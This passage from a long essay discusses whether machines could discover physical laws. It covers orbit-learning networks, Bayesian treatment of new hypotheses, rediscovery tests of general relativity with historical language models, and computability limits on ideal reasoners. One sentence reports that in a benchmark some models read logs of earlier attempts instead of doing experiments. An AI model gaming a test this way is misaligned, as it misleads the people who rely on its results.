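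In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the original network had learned only a blurred map of which bins were next to each other. They trained their own networks on plain numbers instead of bins, adding random noise to make the networks robust to their own errors. They then varied how much of the past a network received as input, and checked whether a simple weighted sum of its internal values could reproduce the force on the planet or the shape of its ellipse.

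| Positions visible to the network | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The network with a long memory learned something like Kepler's model, and the one that saw only two positions learned something like Newton's. Liu's title therefore slightly overstates what the original network learned, since the clear Keplerian model appeared only after his group changed the format. The network with the long memory also predicted orbits better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise, so anyone choosing between the two by their predictions would have chosen the Keplerian one.

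The restriction to two positions is the general pattern shared by the rules for the apple, the spring and the planet. The researchers built it in by hand, whereas a hierarchical learner would have to discover it. It also worked partly because every star in their data had the same mass. Two positions give a planet's velocity but not its acceleration, so if the masses had varied, they would not have been enough to determine how strongly the star was pulling. Liu and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, that the network never outputs a law. The researchers found the force inside it because they knew what to look for. Even if a value can be read out of a network, the network may not use it.

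Giving a network more physics improves both its forecasts and its predictions of force, but only up to a point. Christou and colleagues trained transformers on simulated orbits, and trained some of them to output the planet's angular momentum as well. This is a measure of the planet's rotation around the star that stays constant along an orbit. Over five training runs, the addition reduced the mean squared error of the forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14 square AU. In a separate test like Vafa's, the best of nine networks scored 0.54 for the direction of the force, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.34 for a plain network. The best network had learned to predict how its own internal description of a planet would change. These force results come from a single training run. Better forecasts did not always come with better physics. Another network, which compared the positions and motions of pairs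 of bodies, cut the forecast error by more than two thirds, but the angular momentum drifted more.

Pablo Lemos and colleagues had already recovered Newton's law of gravitation from 30 years of data on the Sun, planets and large moons. But they built Newton's second and third laws of motion into their network, so it only had to find the masses of the bodies and the formula for the force between them. This is a real achievement, but a much smaller step than inferring gravity from pixels.

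MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* quotes Vafa as saying that Newton offered "ideas that were able to generalize to new tasks". A learner that only predicts orbits doesn't need such ideas. Liu suggests training networks on more varied tasks, since fitting ellipses works for orbits but fails for chaotic motion, while Newton's mechanics covers both. The blessing of abstraction is a reason to expect this to help, because data from springs, pendulums and planets can all provide evidence about a law they share. None of these experiments trained a single network on such a mixture.

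## Where new theories come from

The machines in the orbit experiments had help from people who already knew the laws of motion. A reasoner working alone has to come up with its own theories, because Bayes' rule can only rank theories the reasoner already has. Solomonoff's reasoner starts with a list of every possible program, but a physical machine can't list them all. There are about 10⁹⁰ strings of 300 binary digits, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe, and Hutter's lowest guess for the length of the known laws of physics was 16,000 bits.

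### How much evidence does it take to find a theory?

According to a well-known story, someone asked Einstein what he would have said if the eclipse photographs of 1919 had contradicted general relativity. He replied that he would have felt sorry for God, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky defended this apparent arrogance in a 2007 essay. He argued that a reasoner needs about n bits of evidence just to pick out the right hypothesis from 2ⁿ equally probable ones. For 100 million hypotheses, that is about 27 bits. A test that a false hypothesis passes one time in a million would still leave about 100 false candidates. Once a hypothesis reaches even odds, another 10 bits raise its probability to 99.9%. Most of the evidence therefore goes into finding the hypothesis, and Yudkowsky concluded that Einstein must have had a great deal of evidence before anyone photographed the eclipse.

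The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion follows only if the theory was chosen using evidence. Someone can also pick one theory out of 100 million by luck or taste, without any of the 27 bits of evidence. The count also leaves out the work of checking millions of hypotheses to find which one the data favour.

### The catch-all hypothesis

The geologist with the unlabelled crate could allow for quarries that nobody has thought of by adding "some other quarry" to the list. The philosopher Abner Shimony called this the catch-all hypothesis, which says that none of the named theories is true. The geologist can easily give it a prior. But Bayes' rule also requires a likelihood, which here depends on how common fossils are in the other quarry, and nobody can say that without knowing which quarry it is.

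In 2016, Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed "open-minded Bayesianism", a way to reason despite this problem. In one version, the reasoner gives the catch-all a prior but leaves its likelihood as an unknown. Suppose the geologist reserves 10% of the probability for other quarries, divides the rest in the old ratio, and then draws six stones from a large crate, all with fossils.

| Quarry | Prior | Probability of six fossils | Product |
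|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 0.72 | 0.1⁶ = 0.000001 | 0.00000072 |
| Southern | 0.18 | 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.0041 | 0.00074 |
| Some other quarry | 0.10 | unknown | unknown |

The geologist can say that the southern quarry is now 1,024 times as probable as the northern one, but not how probable it is overall. The catch-all would end up with a probability of about 1% if the unknown likelihood were 0.0001, and about 99% if it were 0.5.

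A colleague then mentions a disused eastern quarry where 90% of the stones have fossils. The geologist moves 0.05, half of the catch-all's prior, to the new hypothesis and applies Bayes' rule as if it had been on the list from the start. Its likelihood is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, and multiplying that by the prior gives about 0.027. Among the three named quarries, the eastern one now has a probability of 97%. The southern quarry has fallen from 99.9% to 2.7%, but it is still 1,024 times as probable as the northern one. In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø defended the principle that becoming aware of a new possibility should leave the odds between the old ones unchanged, which they called reverse Bayesianism.

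The method lets the geologist add a new theory without disrupting the rest of the calculation, but it does not determine the theory's prior. If the geologist had given the eastern quarry a prior of 0.001 instead of 0.05, the southern one would still be slightly ahead. The geologist also chooses this number after seeing the fossils, which is one form of the problem of old evidence. John Earman, another philosopher, worried that new theories would use up the reserve. If each takes half of what is left, the tenth starts with a prior of only about 0.0001, however good it is. Rathmanner and Hutter's prior based on program length would avoid both problems, because it does not depend on when anyone thought of the theory. With either prior, it was still the colleague who thought of the eastern quarry.

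Kyle Stanford argued from the history of science in 2006 that the reserve should be large. In his main example, Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each overlooked kinds of explanation for heredity that fitted the evidence they had and that later biologists accepted. If scientists have regularly missed good alternatives, ruling out every known rival to a theory is a weak argument for believing it. A machine that searched more widely would presumably miss fewer, but it could not directly count those it had missed.

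### Explanations or probabilities?

The physicist David Deutsch thinks science aims to find explanations, not to raise the probability of true theories, and that explanatory value does not behave like probability. For example, the denial of "Nuclear fusion powers the Sun" explains nothing, so if the theory scored 0.9 for scientific merit, its denial should score zero. The rules of probability would give it 0.1. He also points out that quantum theory and general relativity contradict each other, so the probability that both are exactly true is zero, yet a physicist who knows both understands more than one who knows neither.

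A Bayesian can reply that probability is only meant to measure how likely a claim is to be true. "It will rain tomorrow or it won't" has a probability of 1, but no Bayesian thinks that makes it a good scientific theory. A reasoner could value theories for how much they explain and use probabilities to judge whether the explanations are right. It could also give a high probability to the claim that quantum theory and general relativity are each accurate in their own domain.

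This answers the objection to having probabilities at all, but a posterior probability still doesn't show anyone which explanations to look for. Deutsch's example is close to Shimony's problem, because the denial of the fusion theory is a catch-all hypothesis, and a Bayesian can't calculate its likelihood either.

### Searching at random, with guidance

A machine that can't list every theory can still move from one theory to another. In 2012, Tomer Ullman, Noah Goodman and Joshua Tenenbaum described theory learning as a guided random search. In their model, a theory is a short set of logical laws about objects and their hidden properties.

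1. Start with any theory and multiply its prior by its likelihood to get a score.
2. Change the theory at random, for example by adding a law, deleting one or altering part of one.
3. If the new theory has a higher score, adopt it. If it has a lower score, adopt it with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old one.
4. Repeat.

If the search corrects for changes that are easier to make in one direction than the other, and runs long enough, it spends time on each theory in proportion to that theory's posterior probability. Magnetism, one of the examples Ullman and his colleagues used, shows why the search has to accept some changes for the worse.

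Suppose a learner has 20 objects and sees only which pairs stick together. Five are magnets, five are iron and ten are plastic, so 35 of the 190 pairs stick. Without a theory, specifying which 35 takes about 127 bits. The learner might first think of a hidden property and a law that any two objects with that property stick together. Marking which objects have the property takes 20 bits. If a law takes 7 bits and specifying the 25 unexplained pairs takes 103, the total is 130 bits, slightly worse than having no theory. The learner could then add a second property and a second law, that objects with the first property also stick to objects with the second. The markings now take 32 bits and the laws 14, and no pairs are left unexplained, so the total drops to 46 bits.

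A learner that changed one law at a time and accepted only improvements would never get past the first law, because adding it makes the description 3 bits longer. The random search accepts that change one time in eight. In Ullman's simulations, individual learners improved in sudden jumps at unpredictable times, though the average over many learners rose smoothly. The researchers also gave the search a set of templates for common kinds of law, which let it make larger changes in one step.

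*AI-Newton* (2025) describes a system that builds its own library of concepts and laws from a collection of physical experiments. It finds laws that hold in particular cases, then looks for general ones. It recovered Newton's second law, his law of gravitation and several conservation laws. Its designers say that it had no prior physical knowledge, but someone had to choose the experiments. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) raises a similar objection to rediscovery in general. The people who build such systems know what they are looking for, and they may unknowingly represent the data in a way that makes the answer easier to find.

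### Was general relativity a case of compression?

In these models, the learner is rewarded for describing its data in fewer bits. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed that the same drive lies behind human science. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can’t jump* (2026) that general relativity is a counterexample. He uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds. Deduction draws out the consequences of premises, induction generalises from examples, and abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy thinks that large language models can do deduction and induction but not abduction. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he accepts that the models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor matches symptoms to a disease, but not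 that they can invent an explanation for which language has no precedent.

His main argument is that Newton's theory left Einstein almost no error to reduce. Experiments had shown that bodies of different materials fall at the same rate to within about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was the drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on a hidden planet, Vulcan. A machine that learned by correcting its errors would have had no reason to replace Newton's concepts of space and time.

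Einstein began working towards general relativity in 1907, when he realised, while writing a review article on special relativity, that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He later called this the happiest thought of his life. He also imagined someone in a sealed box accelerating through space, like titotal's spaceship, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. By 1912 he had inferred that gravity bends light and slows clocks.

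He then worked on the mathematics with his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, and they came very close to the right equations in the winter of 1912–13. They abandoned these equations because they mistakenly thought they would not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. The theory they published in 1913 was much clumsier, though Einstein at first believed the hard part was over. By the summer of 1915 he knew that it gave the wrong orbit for Mercury and could not account for rotation. He published four papers in four weeks that November, and the last contained the final equations. This history counts against Yudkowsky's inference from Einstein's confidence, since Einstein had also picked out the 1913 theory, which was wrong.

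Was the error signal really so weak? If astronomers knew Mercury's drift to within 2 arcseconds per century, the formula used for the apple gives

43² / (2 × 2² × ln 2) ≈ 333 bits

against Newton's theory with no unseen matter. That is a strong signal, even if nobody should trust a bell curve so far from its centre. But a hidden planet could remove it. Describing the planet's mass and orbit might take 60 bits, far fewer than a new geometry would seem to need. Astronomers failed to find Vulcan, but they could replace it with a cloud of dust, as Hugo von Seeliger did in 1906. Zahavy is therefore right that a machine trying only to fit the planets would probably have patched Newton's theory.

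The best reply is that Einstein was compressing theories rather than measurements. By 1907 physicists had good evidence for both special relativity and Newton's gravity, but the two conflict, because Newton's gravity acts instantly and relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. A description of all the data would need both theories, plus a rule for when to use each. It would also have to state separately that the mass in Newton's law of motion equals the mass in his law of gravity. A theory that derived all this from one principle could be shorter than that description, even if it were longer than Newton's law alone.

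Zahavy anticipates this reply and answers that simplicity is often visible only in hindsight. Einstein tried equations he later abandoned and used unfamiliar geometry, which made the theory more complicated before it became simpler. This is a good objection to a search that requires progress at every step, but not to ranking finished theories by length, because the ranking does not depend on how anyone reached them.

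The magnet example has the same difficulty on a small scale. If non-Euclidean geometry had added 100 bits before it saved any, the random search would have accepted it about once in 10³⁰ attempts. A search with a library of mathematics would do much better, since naming one of 1,000 textbook structures takes only 10 bits. Einstein had such a library in the work of Riemann and his successors, and Grossmann knew where to find the geometry Einstein needed.

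Unification alone would not have led to general relativity, however. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had a theory of gravity that was compatible with special relativity, made all bodies fall alike and was simpler than Einstein's. Nordström's theory predicts an extra drift for Mercury of about −7 arcseconds per century. Einstein and Grossmann's theory of 1913 predicts about 18, and general relativity predicts 43. With measurements good to 2 arcseconds, the observed drift would favour general relativity over Einstein and Grossmann's theory, the closer rival, by more than 100 bits. So the anomaly was very useful for choosing among the theories, though it had done little to start the search for them.

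Zahavy concedes that a language model might detect that Maxwell's equations conflict with Newton's absolute time, much as it detects a bug in a program. This weakens his argument further, because a contradiction between two well-tested theories is also an error signal, and a machine needs no new measurements to find it.

Zahavy thinks the machine would still lack a way to invent the principle that resolves the conflict. Einstein imagined what the person in the box would experience, so Zahavy recommends giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act, for example by cutting a lift's cable. This could well suggest hypotheses. But a simulator running Newton's laws would also show everything in the falling lift floating together. Einstein went further and extended the equivalence from falling bodies to light and clocks, which a simulator could confirm only if someone had already programmed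 it in.

### Asking a machine to rediscover relativity

The Chinese journalist 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, summarises a report in *Nature* on attempts to settle the matter by experiment. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a language model on what people knew up to 1911, to see whether it could find general relativity. Einstein published the equivalence of gravity and acceleration in his review of 1907, so a model with a 1911 cutoff could read about it. The experiment would therefore test whether the model could find the equations, which is the part Zahavy already thinks a machine might manage.

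In 2026, a group of researchers published rules for a more general trial, the Einstein test. A committee chooses a historical breakthrough without telling the system's developers, and collects the knowledge available before it. The system may train only on this material, but it can ask for experiments. A team of experts supplies the result if scientists of the time had it or could have got it, and otherwise explains that the experiment was not feasible. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or better. The proposal leaves open how many breakthroughs a system would have to reproduce, and how to pose the question without revealing which facts turned out to matter.

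Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried a simpler version. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes how he trained one of his models, first on 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from before 1900 and then on physics texts. He then used reinforcement learning to train it to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. This version scored 0.58 on his physics evaluation, and he reports that a later one did better. *GPT-1905* describes a sister model with 3.29 billion parameters, whose training text ends just before special relativity.

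According to 张, Hla's model once produced an answer in which light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which is not far from Einstein's explanation of the photoelectric effect. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment with the lift. Most of its answers failed, and they tended to imitate the language of old physics books without connecting the phenomena. The failures are weak evidence about larger models, because Hla's had so little to learn from. The successes are also hard to interpret, because someone who knew modern physics chose the puzzles. A physicist in 1899 would have had to work out that the photoelectric effect deserved more attention than hundreds of other unexplained observations.

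*Introducing talkie* presents a larger historical model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that its makers did not use modern AI systems to read the scanned pages, because such systems can insert present-day facts into old documents. It also warns that instructing a modern model to answer as if it were living in the past does not reliably remove its present-day knowledge.

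Keeping later knowledge out is difficult even for models trained from scratch. Nick Levine and colleagues found that their 1930 model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, partly because old documents often carry the wrong date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures such leaks with descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A model without leaks should assign lower probabilities to descriptions of events after its cutoff than to those of earlier events, and should not be able to recall the later events. The probabilities assigned by the historical models did fall around their cutoff dates. But a general test like this could miss a few pages about relativity, which would be enough to spoil the experiment.

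Another approach is to disguise the problem. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn landmark discoveries into puzzles without technical terms, so that a model has to work out the solution instead of remembering it. An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much memory can contribute, and how hard it is to remove its influence. The researchers gave a 20-billion-parameter language model pairs of theories and asked which one reinterpreted the facts instead of patching an old idea. One pair was Einstein's relativity and the theory of Hendrik Lorentz, who kept the ether, the supposed medium of light, by proposing that objects shrink as they move through it.

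The model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials when the researchers named the theories, but in only 48% when they replaced the names and terms. Guessing would score 50%. The exception was relativity, which the model got right every time, apparently because it recognised the formula. The experiment covered only five pairs and one fairly small model, but the result is a reason to be cautious about using relativity in any rediscovery test, because a model may recognise the theory from a single square root.

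Invented worlds avoid the problem, since nobody has written about their laws. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, has built a benchmark in which models must discover the hidden rules of simulated worlds. In early runs, some models looked through the logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments.

### Choosing a question worth years of work

In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) divide discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks or principles. They give examples of AI making the first two kinds of discovery, such as protein folding and a formula for the concentration of dark matter. They found no examples of the third kind, which includes general relativity.

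They attribute this to the difficulty of estimating which new ideas are worth the effort, rather than to a lack of creativity. In their view, new ideas are easy to come up with. An OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős by combining techniques from two fields, and an Anthropic model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, another long-standing problem. Physicists rarely write down how they judge which ideas to pursue, so models have little to learn from. Training also pushes language models towards a field's consensus, whereas Einstein held on to an unusual idea for years.

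Their proposed remedy is a program that adopts temporary axioms, derives their consequences, and changes the axioms when they lead to a contradiction or disagree with the data. This resembles Ullman's random search, with symbolic algebra to do the derivations. It would have the same difficulty with ideas that get worse before they get better, unless it could estimate where an unpromising theory might lead. A Bayesian could in principle learn that estimate, like any other probability, from the record of which research programmes succeeded, but the record contains very few theories like general relativity.

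Physicists make a similar complaint about newer models. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, and that in some cases where it disagreed with the experts' solutions, the experts had made mistakes in their calculations. But the physicist Suvrat Raju thinks current models lack scientific taste, the ability to choose a question worth studying.

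In November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at OpenAI, claimed progress on a theory of the kind Shalyt and colleagues had found missing. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), his 83-page preprint proposes a new approach to quantum gravity, the attempt to unite general relativity with quantum theory. He wrote it in close collaboration with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* reports a hostile reception. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim wrote that the paper does not come close to a quantum theory of gravity, and the mathematician Peter Woit dismissed it as a publicity stunt. Another physicist, Nirmalya Kajuri, was impressed by the volume of calculation, which he thought would once have taken years. Even if the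 result survives peer review, it will be hard to say how much of the central idea came from the model, because Chandrasekaran worked with it throughout.

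## Reasoning with finite computation

Finding a theory and working out its predictions both take computation. Solomonoff's reasoner, unlike any physical machine, has an unlimited supply of it.

### Why no computer can run the ideal

Solomonoff's reasoner eventually learns every computable sequence, and Putnam proved that no computable method can. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give a short proof that no program can implement this reasoner. Suppose a program could calculate M(x), the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x. A second program, 10,000 bits long including the first, could then print Putnam's sequence for M, in which each new digit has a probability of at most one half. M falls by at least half with every digit, so after 10,001 digits it is at most 2^(−10,001). But the second program prints these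 digits, and its own weight of 2^(−10,000) counts towards M, so M must be at least 2^(−10,000). This is a contradiction, so no program can calculate M.

The difficulty comes from programs that reproduce the data so far and then run for a long time, perhaps a billion steps, without printing anything. Such a program might print a 1 on the next step or never print again, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which. A computer can therefore only keep a provisional total.

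Leike and Hutter think an ideal is useless unless a computer can at least approach it in the limit. The computer's answers must get closer to the right one the longer it runs, even if nobody can tell how close they are. A computer can approach Solomonoff's predictions this way, but on some universal machines it can't if we exclude the programs that print the data and then stop for good. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), also by Leike and Hutter, proves that a computer can't approach AIXI this way either, but that for any fixed margin it can approach an agent whose expected reward is within that margin of AIXI's.

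### Levin search and AIXItl

An obvious remedy is to penalise slow programs or exclude them. Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, looks for an answer that a computer can check quickly, such as a program that prints a given set of data. It runs all programs side by side, gives each program p a fraction 2^(−ℓ(p)) of the computing time, where ℓ(p) is its length in bits, and checks whatever comes out. According to Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, if p finds an answer, the whole search takes at most

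2^(ℓ(p)) × (time to run p + time to check its answer).

If a 40-bit program (the length of five typed characters) could find the answer in one second, Levin search might need 2^40 seconds, or about 35,000 years.

*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) mentions that the same idea leads to a computable version of Kolmogorov complexity, in which each doubling of the running time adds as much complexity as one extra bit of length. Solomonoff's prior does not penalize a theory for being slow to compute, but this version would add a penalty of about 10 bits to a theory that took a thousand times as long to compute as its rival.

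Hutter found a way to replace the factor 2^(ℓ(p)) with 5. His algorithm spends a tenth of its time searching all possible proofs for any showing that a program solves the problem within a certain time. It spends another tenth calculating those time limits, and the rest running the program with the best limit so far. The proof search is a one-off, but Hutter's bound on the number of steps it takes contains the factor 40 × 2^(L+1) for a proof L bits long, which is nearly 10^303 for a proof of 1,000 bits. He admits that his bounds on such constants are "tremendous", and that the method does not help at all with poorly specified problems, which surely include finding the right theory of gravity.

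Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* applies similar ideas to AIXI. The resulting agent, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps in each cycle of observation and action.

1. Before it starts, it goes through every string of a set length l_P and picks out the valid proofs that a program never overestimates its future reward. It keeps the programs with such a proof.
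2. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs. Each outputs an action and an estimate of the reward to come.
3. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

The set-up takes time of order l_P² × 2^(l_P), and each cycle takes time of order 2^l × t. The set-up usually takes far longer than the cycles, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. Hutter calls the factor 2^l "unreasonably large". If l were 16,000 bits, his lowest guess for the length of the laws of physics, 2^l would be about 10^4816.

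### How much could the universe search?

The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, calculated an upper limit on all computation so far. Quantum mechanics allows a system with energy E to perform at most 2E/(πħ) elementary operations per second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. One kilogram of matter, converted entirely into energy, could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. Lloyd calculated that all the matter within our horizon could have performed at most about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang.

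Since 10^120 is about 2^399, a computer made of the entire universe could have tried every program of about 400 bits, if each took only one operation.

| Computation | Operations | Length of program it could search |
|---|---|---|
| All computers up to 2001 (Lloyd's high estimate) | 2 × 10^31 | 104 bits |
| The whole universe so far | 10^120 | 399 bits |
| Enough for Hutter's lowest guess at the laws of physics | 10^4816 | 16,000 bits |

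Better hardware would hardly change these lengths, because a machine a million times faster could search programs only 20 bits longer. A quantum computer needs roughly the square root of the usual number of steps for this kind of search, which would raise a 400-bit limit to only 800 bits.

However, the limit applies only to a search that gets no guidance until it reaches the complete answer. Suppose a 400-bit theory has ten parts of 40 bits each, and each part improves the predictions as soon as it is added. A machine could then find the parts one at a time, in at most 10 × 2^40 trials, or about 10^13. A 16,000-bit theory built the same way would take about 4 × 10^14 trials, compared with about 10^4816 without guidance. Real theories, including general relativity, do not divide so neatly, but this reduction is still the best reason to think that a physical machine could find laws of physics.

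### When the probabilities are hard to calculate

A machine that has found a good hypothesis may still be unable to work out the probabilities it implies. Researchers often represent hypotheses as Bayesian networks, diagrams that record how the probability of each variable depends on the variables that directly influence it. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) reviews the main results. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard, so a method that was fast for every network would also quickly solve a huge class of other problems, including finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, though nobody has proved that it doesn't. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even approximating the probabilities is NP-hard.

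An example shows why approximation doesn't help. Someone sets 300 switches by tossing a coin for each, and then tosses one more coin. If the last coin lands heads, a lamp lights only if the switches satisfy every rule on a long list, such as "switch 4 is on or switch 9 is off". If it lands tails, the lamp lights only if all 300 switches are off. The problem is to calculate the probability that the last coin landed heads, given that the lamp is lit.

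If s of the 2^300 settings obey all the rules, the answer is s/(s + 1). This is zero if no setting obeys them and at least one half otherwise. An estimate accurate to within 0.2 would therefore show whether any setting obeys all the rules. For some lists of rules, every known method takes impossibly long to determine this.

Huggins also describes a more encouraging result by Dagum and Luby (1997). A fast random-sampling method can approximate the probabilities in a network if none of its influences is close to all-or-nothing. This result does not apply to the lamp, because the switches completely determine whether it lights. Many physical laws also completely determine their outcomes, so precise theories may be among the harder ones to reason with. But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, as *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* (2013) points out in defence of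 methods that identify the most difficult parts of a particular network and simplify them.

### Stored abstractions

Data can imply more than a machine can extract from them. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues that intelligent systems get around this limit mainly by storing and reusing abstractions, which are rules and concepts they have already worked out. For example, a child who first multiplies by repeated addition later memorises the products of single digits and uses them to multiply longer numbers. In this view, the number of abstractions a system can store and apply matters more than how fast it learns new ones. The search calculations support this view, because a stored concept that shortens a theory by 100 bits makes an exhaustive search for that theory about 10^30 times faster.

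The post's author also makes the stronger claim that a superintelligence with no knowledge of the world is mathematically impossible, because it could not skip any of the steps in a discovery. A helpful inductive bias would let it skip some, but the author considers such a bias a form of knowledge. If a network's random starting values happened to match those of a fully trained network, it would have the trained network's knowledge without having learned it. People are not good enough at designing such biases by hand, and another superintelligence that designed them would have had to get its own knowledge from somewhere.

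This does not prove impossibility. The author never estimates the minimum number of steps needed to discover gravity, and concedes in a footnote that it might grow only in proportion to the data. AIXItl is close to a counterexample. It contains no facts about the world, and its program can be short because its length grows only with the logarithms of its limits. Yet its choices, judged by a prior like Solomonoff's, are at least as good as those of any program within its limits whose estimates can be proved sound. It would still have to learn physics from data, and its running time is impractically long. So a very capable learner that starts with no knowledge of the world is mathematically possible, and the obstacle to building one is practical.

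A commenter on *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* offered AlphaZero as a practical counterexample. This DeepMind program from 2017 started with little more than the rules of chess and became stronger than any human within hours by playing against itself. Another commenter replied that it had generated an enormous amount of high-quality data in those hours. Someone then asked whether the webcam reasoner could play several million games of Go against itself while thinking about the three frames. The author guessed that it could, since that would count as a lot of processing.

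This is a significant concession, because Yudkowsky compares his reasoner to a civilisation that has ten years for each frame. A reasoner with that much time could work out a lot of mathematics before the second frame. But it couldn't learn physics the way AlphaZero learned chess, because it wouldn't start with the laws of our universe as AlphaZero started with the rules of the game.

Commenters also discussed how much knowledge a good learner needs at the start. One pointed out that human DNA holds less than a gigabyte, which suggests that people inherit less than that. The author found the figure surprisingly low, but replied that DNA does nothing without the machinery of a living body, which may contain further information. Even allowing generously for that, a computer could easily store the total. Evolution found this information in small steps over billions of years, but finding it by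 exhaustive search would be infeasible, since a gigabyte is eight billion bits.

### Mercury and the problem of old evidence

Bayes' rule doesn't account for the work of deriving predictions. Its usual form assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. This assumption follows from a basic law of probability, which is that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Every mathematical truth follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian has to be as certain of the 87,653rd digit of π as it is of simple arithmetic.

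The philosopher Clark Glymour showed in 1980 that this causes trouble in science too. Astronomers had known about Mercury's extra drift for more than half a century when Einstein derived it from general relativity in November 1915. Let e be the drift and T the theory. Since everyone already knew e, its probability was 1, with or without the theory. Bayes' rule then gives

P(T | e) = P(e | T) × P(T) / P(e) = 1 × P(T) / 1 = P(T).

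On this account, the drift could not support the theory at all. But Einstein and other physicists considered it strong support.

One reply is to ask how probable the drift would have been if nobody had known about it. Rathmanner and Hutter similarly judge every theory on all the data, regardless of when the theory was invented. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Daniel Garber accepted that this kind of reply explains why Mercury's drift still counts as evidence today. But he denied that it could explain why Einstein became more confident in 1915, since Einstein already knew about the drift.

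Garber's answer is that Einstein learned the logical fact that his theory implies the drift. Suppose Einstein had given the theory odds of 1 to 4 before doing the calculation. Suppose he also thought the calculation would give the observed drift with probability 0.9 if the theory was true, allowing for some effect of dust near the Sun, and 0.05 if it was false. The result of 43 arcseconds would then have raised the odds by a factor of 18, to 4.5 to 1. This is about four bits of evidence, obtained without any new observation.

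A logically omniscient reasoner could not learn from the calculation, because it would have known the result from the start. To allow for such learning, Garber treats "T implies e" as a single unanalysed statement, so the laws of probability do not force it to have a probability of 0 or 1. On his account, old evidence such as the drift adds no support when someone builds a theory specifically to produce it, because they know in advance that the theory will do so and have already taken this into account in their prior.

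Garber's repair shows that a Bayesian can learn from a calculation, but it gives no way to choose numbers like 0.9 and 0.05. He thinks that not knowing the first prime number above a million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many books are in the Library of Congress. A reasoner that has to guess at such facts needs a standard for judging its guesses.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard based on a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. Meanwhile, a slow, reliable process proves theorems over time. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can work out reasonably quickly could earn unlimited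 profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose the reasoner has not calculated the millionth digit of π and gives each of the ten possible values a probability of one half. A trader can sell it one share in each value for 50 cents, with a share paying $1 if its value is correct. The trader collects $5 and pays out $1 whatever the digit is. If the reasoner kept making this mistake on later digits, the trader's profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore learn to give the ten values probabilities that add up to about 1, and it can do so long before anyone calculates the digits. If no quick method predicts the digits, its probability for each value also approaches 10%.

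Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that meets this standard, and they prove that any reasoner that does so has many other desirable properties.

- Its probabilities become logically consistent in the limit.
- It recognises many patterns in mathematics before it can prove them. If a program only ever produces outputs in a certain range, for example, the reasoner learns this in good time.
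- It learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.
- In the limit, it does at least as well as Solomonoff's prior at predicting sequences.

The last property seems to conflict with Putnam's argument, but the guarantee applies only after unlimited computing time, and no one can say how much time is enough for a particular question. The researchers admit that the known limits on how slowly the algorithm improves are poor, that it uses its resources inefficiently and that it has no way of deciding what to reason about. They call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A physicist in Einstein's position would want a sensible probability for a particular calculation by a certain date, which logical induction does not guarantee.

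### Approximate Bayesian machines

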